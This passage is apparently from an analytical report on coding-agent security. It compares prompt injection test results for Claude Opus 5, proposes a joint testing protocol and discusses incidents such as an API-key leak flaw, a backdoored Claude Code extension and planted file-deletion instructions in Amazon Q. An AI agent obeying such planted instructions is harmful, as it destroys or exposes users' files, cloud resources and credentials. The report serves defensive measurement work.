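Outsiders have also changed what Anthropic measures. For several releases, Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on an older set of attacks from Gray Swan, so their scores differed little. Anthropic replaced that test with one that Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes and several AI developers had built together. The new test draws on a competition in which participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios, and it contains 1,130 attacks.

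The new set restored the differences between models. Its designers selected attacks that worked on several models, which is sensible for comparing companies but tends to exclude attacks that work on only one product. Someone who studied Claude Code might produce an attack of that kind. The set is also now fixed, so vendors can eventually reach the maximum score on it too.

A live bounty avoids both limitations because participants attack the newest model directly. Anthropic had reported results from such a bounty in earlier system cards, but the one for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published that model's card. The card therefore lacked the test that most resembles Rehberger's work.

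### A procedure for reconciling two results

When two results seem to conflict, the steps below start with those that need only the published reports.

1. Rewrite each result as one sentence that includes its conditions. Here, the sentences are that no success occurred in ten runs each of 72 prompt injection scenarios, and that three variants of another attack succeeded in 10 of 15 runs. Both can be true.
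2. Work out whether chance could produce the difference. If Rehberger had reported one success in 15 runs of an attack from Trajectory's own set, a few more runs would have been the obvious next step. With 10 in 15, more runs would make the rate more precise but wouldn't remove the conflict.
3. Compare the test records and list the gaps. Trajectory Labs could say which build ran Opus 5, Rehberger could confirm his version, and Anthropic could say which reviewing model each of them faced.
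4. Score each test by the other's definition. Rehberger's logs should show whether his code had access to anything worth stealing, and Trajectory's logs should show whether any attack ran code without meeting its definition of harm. If some did, the zero would partly reflect the scoring.
5. Exchange the attacks and run each set under the other tester's conditions. In this case it is the most informative step, because it separates the effect of the attacks from the effect of the set-up.
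6. Return to the public claims and remove whatever goes beyond the evidence. "No attack in this set succeeded" remains, and so does "a skilled attacker could get through in August". "Every attack" has to go, and so does any suggestion that Rehberger showed auto mode to be worse than human approval.

### The joint test

Anthropic, Rehberger and Trajectory Labs could settle most of the remaining questions together by agreeing on a definition of success in advance and running all attacks on one version of Claude Code, with its own tools. Anthropic would have to keep the reviewing model on its servers unchanged until the tests ended, because no outsider can do that.

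The test should cover both the August configuration and a current one. Testers who script their runs would need to select auto mode explicitly, because scripted sessions still started in Manual in version 2.1.322, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. The test should also include Opus 5.5 as well as Opus 5, since Anthropic's published prompt injection results for Opus 5.5 leave out its production safeguards.

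The test should use three sets of attacks: Trajectory's scenarios, Rehberger's variants, and new attacks by people who get a fixed amount of time to study the product. When a new attack works, the testers should measure it in fresh runs. They should run each set in auto mode and with permission checks off, and have a sample of developers review the same actions in Manual mode. The test should also include harmless tasks, to show how often auto mode wrongly blocks them. UK AISI's CodeIPI already includes such tasks and also records whether the agent warned about the attack.

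The sample sizes needed are manageable. If an attack worked 90% of the time with permission checks off and 60% in auto mode, about 32 runs in each mode would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people stopped 14% of attacks and auto mode stopped a third of attacks, the same chance would require about 80 attacks reviewed by people and 80 by auto mode. Each person should see only one attack, because people who have just caught one will be more alert. When the observed rate is zero, lowering the upper bound on the true rate from about 4% to 1% would take roughly 300 different scenarios, and this would probably be the most expensive part.

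| Possible outcome | What would follow |
| :--- | :--- |
| Rehberger's variants work and Trajectory's scenarios still fail | Both August results hold, and the choice of attacks explains the difference |
| His variants work in the August configuration but not in the current one | Something Anthropic changed has stopped these variants |
| His variants work as often in auto mode as with checks off | Auto mode adds little or no protection against this attack |
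| People in Manual mode stop his variants no more often than auto mode does | Anthropic's claim about average users holds for this attack |
| New attackers also get through in the time allowed | The weakness is wider than one researcher's attack |

A government institute such as UK AISI would be a suitable organiser, because it doesn't sell coding agents and already works with the companies that do. The parties should agree on a publication date before the first run, and the institute should publish every count on that date, whichever side the results favour. It could share the attack text only with the vendor and with researchers who agree to repeat the test.

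## From a demonstrated flaw to risk in use

Even a well-run joint test would measure only how often an attack succeeds once it has reached an agent. The harm in practice also depends on how many people run the affected version and settings, how easily an attacker reaches them, whether anyone tries, and how fast the fix spreads. A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

victims = exposed users × share who meet the attack × attack success rate

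Security research mostly measures how often an attack succeeds against users who encounter it. The number of victims also depends on how many users are exposed and what share of them encounter the attack. Exposure falls as a fix spreads, and the share who encounter the attack depends on attackers' effort, and so on what they stand to gain. If any of these three quantities is close to zero, there will be few victims, however alarming the demonstration.

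### One flaw, step by step

The Claude Code flaw that exposed API keys (CVE-2026-21852) is a convenient example because the attack should have worked nearly every time, which leaves two quantities to estimate.

| Step | Known | Guesswork |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Affected version | Every version before 2.0.65; Anthropic fixed the flaw on 28 December 2025 | How many people ran those versions, and for how long |
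| Affected settings | The key left before the user answered the trust question, so the permission mode made no difference | How many users had an API key to lose |
| Reach | The developer had to start Claude Code in a hostile folder | How often developers do that |
| Attempts | Criminals plant malicious code in development projects | Whether anyone used this flaw |
| Gain | Stolen AI keys can run up large bills | What a typical Claude Code user's key is worth |
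| Spread of the fix | Claude Code updates itself when it starts | How many people had turned updates off |

Donenfeld and Vanunu published the flaw on 25 February 2026, 59 days after the fix. Most users had probably updated by then, since Anthropic described the updates as automatic in an earlier advisory that GitLab reproduces. But anyone who found the flaw before December could have used it against any user.

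Hostile development projects are a realistic way to deliver an attack. Microsoft describes a campaign in which attackers hid malicious code in ordinary-looking project files, and the code ran when the developer started the application. Those attackers didn't need a flaw in an AI tool, because their victims ran the code themselves. The additional victims of CVE-2026-21852 would mainly have been developers who examined such a project with Claude Code but never ran it. The flaw itself therefore contributes less harm than hostile projects cause in total.

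Evidence about what attackers gain from a stolen key comes from keys they stole in other ways. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports two cases that Wiz traced. In both, someone tested the stolen key within 30 minutes. Heavy use of the first key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The second key turned up seven days after the theft with what looked like a group reselling access, and was used for about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. At list prices, the usage in the two cases cost more than $100,000 in total. Wiz presumably noticed these cases because of their size, so they don't show what an average stolen key is worth.

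Invented numbers show how much the unknowns matter. Suppose a million people used Claude Code with an API key, 10% still had an old version when Check Point published, and one in 10,000 of those opened a hostile project in the following month. Attackers would then have stolen ten keys. If the share on old versions could be from 1% to 20%, and the rate of opening hostile projects from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 200 keys. ThaiCERT's severity score of 5.3 would be the same at either end of that range. Most of the uncertainty comes from how often users open hostile projects, so that rate would be the most useful thing to measure.

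### The malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the store where Cursor users get editor add-ons. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it was available from about 2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an analysis of the malicious extension by the macOS security company Phorion. The extension tried to install a backdoor using SSH, a standard way of logging in to a computer remotely. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys.

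At most 5,000 people received the extension, and the attacker could probably log in to far fewer machines. Cursor explains that turning on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows computers. Phorion also found a programming error that often made the extension skip this step on Macs, but warned that a Mac with remote login already on was open to the attacker. Nobody has published a count of the machines the attacker entered.

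Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack to an access key that Fireworks AI had exposed. Cursor had issued the key to Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker then copied stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and found working credentials in some of them, which gave access to several of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker used another stolen credential to place the tampered extension in the marketplace's cache, which holds the copies served to users. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

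The attacker didn't have to deceive a model, and a stricter permission mode would have protected no one. The incident still had a cause specific to coding agents, because their session records can contain any secret a developer pastes in or the agent reads. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports Cursor's estimate that the stolen records came from fewer than 0.05% of users and that exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers. Even this small share let the attacker go further.

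Published research had described the general danger. Barbero (2025), in *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, reported that Wiz had found leaked publishing credentials for Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's open-source extension store. AIR's Plugin4Shell had shown in September 2026 that automatic updates could deliver substituted code. But the route from a supplier's leaked key through old session records to the marketplace appears to have been new.

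Early accounts of the incident contained mistakes. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) named Open VSX as the source, as did Phorion. A researcher at Manifold Security disputed this, and Cursor later investigated and concluded that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's official extension had been compromised. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313. Cursor added 2.1.312 the next day, so users of that version who read only the first notice might not have checked their machines.

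According to *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), Fireworks was the first of nine AI developer platforms to disclose incidents in October. The others included OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. By early November the count had reached at least 14. Infobae reports that Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group. Some OpenCode users reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars, but nobody has independently verified their reports.

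### Amazon Q in July 2025

An outsider attacked Amazon Q Developer by getting instructions for its AI agent into the public source code of Amazon's extension for VS Code. The instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped them in version 1.84.0 on 17 July 2025, and released a clean version, 1.85.0, about a week later, after security researchers warned about the problem.

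According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and no customer's systems were changed. The extension had more than 900,000 installs at the time, but that total covers all versions, so the number of people who received the malicious version is unknown. Errors in the attacker's code limited the damage in both this case and Cursor's, but users can't count on such errors.

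Amazon blamed a credential in its build system that had more access than it needed. Researchers had warned about this mistake for years, because it can affect any project that automatically builds changes from strangers. They had also shown that agents may obey planted instructions. Unusually, the vendor's own update delivered those instructions, so the attacker didn't have to lure anyone to a web page or a hostile project.

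### Counterfeit extensions

The best-documented financial loss came from a cruder attack. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* covers a case, reported by the security company Kaspersky in July 2025, in which a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a counterfeit extension in Cursor from the Open VSX store. The counterfeit copied a genuine extension's description and logo and ranked above it in search results. According to Snyk, the team behind Microsoft's own store said it removed the malicious extension there within seconds. A developer's risk therefore depended on which store their editor used.

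The counterfeit extension showed 54,000 downloads, but that probably overstates the number of victims. Cybernews' *Vibe coders lose crypto after installing extensions on popular marketplaces* reports that Koi Security linked 24 more malicious extensions to the same group and recovered its written plan, which called for a script to inflate the download count to 50,000.

Other criminals have borrowed the names of AI tools. After Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026, fake copies carrying password-stealing malware appeared within 24 hours, according to Trend Micro. Pluto Security (2026) described a June campaign on Open VSX that included counterfeit extensions related to Claude, Gemini and Cline. Mascellino (2026), in *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*, reported 77 counterfeits in August, 19 of which collected identifying information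 from developers' projects and build systems. Fake downloads existed before coding agents, but the agents' popularity gives attackers new names to use.

In one case, published research and apparent abuse match closely. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported Koi's finding that Cursor, Windsurf and Google Antigravity recommended some extensions that existed in Microsoft's store but not on Open VSX, where an attacker could register the missing names. In the forum thread *Flawed extension scanning*, a Cursor user reports that Cursor automatically carried over an extension from their old VS Code installation, but someone else had claimed its name on Open VSX and published malicious code under it. The user noticed by examining the code. It is unclear whether this happened before or after Koi published its research.

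There is little public evidence that criminals have used the agents' own features. AI Productivity's *Active Malware Campaign Targets Claude Code Users via Compromised npm Packages* reports that malware in 32 software packages hid backdoors in Claude Code's configuration files. The site is minor, so the report needs confirmation. If the report is right, attackers have abused the same kind of file as in Check Point's research, but to keep access to machines they had already infected. The packages' roughly 117,000 weekly downloads measure popularity, not infections.

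### Would anyone notice?

Most of the flaws that researchers have disclosed in coding agents have no publicly known victims. Examples include CVE-2026-21852 and the flaw that Docker fixed on 30 November 2026 in Docker Sandboxes, which isolates coding agents from the rest of a developer's computer. Attackers may not have exploited these flaws, or nobody may have detected the attacks.

The circumstances of a flaw sometimes make the first explanation plausible. CVE-2025-52882 let a malicious website connect to Claude Code's editor extensions. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) calls the flaw critical and warns of possible remote command execution. Anthropic's advisory describes a narrower risk, in which a website could read files in VS Code and similar editors but could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. Anthropic patched the extensions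 on 13 June 2025, ten days before it published the advisory, and the vulnerable versions have since been removed from the extension stores. Attackers who learned of the flaw from the advisory therefore had little time to exploit it and few easy targets.

Other evidence suggests that attacks on developers are easy to miss. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) describes a campaign that Aikido found in November 2026, in which attackers placed malicious changes in 8,093 GitHub repositories over three days. The attackers removed the changes afterward, and in one project they did so after about 50 seconds. Someone who inspected one of these repositories an hour after the removal would have seen nothing wrong. An attacker could hide instructions for a coding agent in the same way, and the only remaining copy might be in the victim's session log.

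Victims may also be unable to connect the harm to its cause. In Wiz's two cases, the large bills came days after the theft, and a developer who received one would have little reason to suspect a project they had opened the week before. A malicious extension is easier to investigate because every victim receives the same file and researchers can examine it afterwards.

Whether a lack of reported attacks is good evidence that a flaw has not been used depends on how often attacks become public. Suppose attackers had used a flaw against 100 people, and each case independently had a 1% chance of being reported. The chance of no reports at all would be 37%. With a 10% chance per case, it would be about 0.003%. Nobody has measured the reporting rate for coding agents.

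The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against very large attacks than against small ones. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* describes ten days of attacks in November 2026 through a flaw in web server software. The security company CloudSEK could measure the campaign because it recovered the attackers' log of 1.9 million lines. Those attackers could search the internet for vulnerable servers, whereas exploiting a flaw in a coding agent usually requires a developer to open something. If someone had exploited a coding agent on a comparable scale, investigators would probably have found traces by now. An attack on a few dozen carefully chosen victims could easily have gone unnoticed.

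### Why counting flaws doesn't rank products

Like known attacks, counts of known flaws are a poor guide to which product is safest, because they largely reflect who looked and how hard. Suppose researchers find 20 flaws in a popular agent over 100 days of testing and four in a rival over ten days. The popular agent has five times as many known flaws but half as many per day of testing. The daily rate is also biased against the rival, because testers tend to find the easiest flaws first, which raises the rate for short tests.

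Anyone can read the source code of Codex's command-line tool, which makes its flaws easier to find whether or not it has more of them than other tools. Vendors also differ in what they accept as a flaw, so the same behaviour can add to one product's CVE count but not to another's.

Since researchers seldom publish failed attempts, a product with no known flaws may have survived a dozen serious attempts or attracted none.

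Security companies also have reasons to choose the largest available number. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* counts everyone who might have seen one of the misleading extension recommendations. Koi had registered some of the missing names to keep attackers out, and one harmless placeholder received more than 500 installs even though its description said it was a placeholder. This much smaller number is more useful evidence because it shows that people install what their editor recommends. The total for all the missing names would be higher, and some of the 500 installs may have been automated downloads.

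Still, selection effects can't easily explain why researchers find the same kind of flaw in many unrelated products. Extra attention may explain why one product has more reported flaws than another, but it can't create a flaw. Wiz found mishandled links in the products of six vendors, and the KAIST team found them in most of the agents it examined. This is strong evidence that developers of coding agents tend to make the same mistake, even if many other products went untested.

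The argument depends on the products being unrelated, and some aren't. Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity all recommended missing extensions because they are built on VS Code and inherited Microsoft's list. Their shared failure is closer to one mistake than three. Claude Code, which began as a terminal program, and Cursor, a full editor, both mishandled links, which is more informative because the two presumably share little code. Anyone making this argument should check where the faulty part came from.

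### Data that would improve the estimate

Vendors could fill the first gap in the calculation by publishing how many active users still run a vulnerable version one day, one week and one month after releasing a fix. Anthropic has published figures on users' permission settings, so it can evidently collect such data. Breaking these counts down by permission mode would show how many people each finding affects.

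The share of users who encounter an attack is harder to measure. Vendors whose safeguards scan incoming text could report how often they detect hidden instructions in real sessions, after people have checked a sample for false alarms. These reports would miss attacks that the safeguards fail to recognise. A company could catch some of those by putting fake keys on developers' machines and watching for any attempt to use them, since nobody would have a legitimate reason to. To trace a theft to its cause, the company would also need to keep the agent's session logs, with real secrets removed so that the logs don't become another target.

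Incident reports would be more useful if they separately counted people who received malicious code, people whose machines ran it, and people who lost something. Cursor's limit of 5,000 covers only the first group. Companies that cancel stolen AI keys could also record how each key leaked, if the owner knows.

Researchers could announce a test for flaws before starting it, then report the hours spent and the attempts that failed. Two teams that separately test the same version could also estimate how many flaws remain, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same ones, the estimated total is *ab/c*. With 12 and 10 flaws and four in common, the estimate is 30. The teams would have found 18 different flaws, leaving about 12 undiscovered. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both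 teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.
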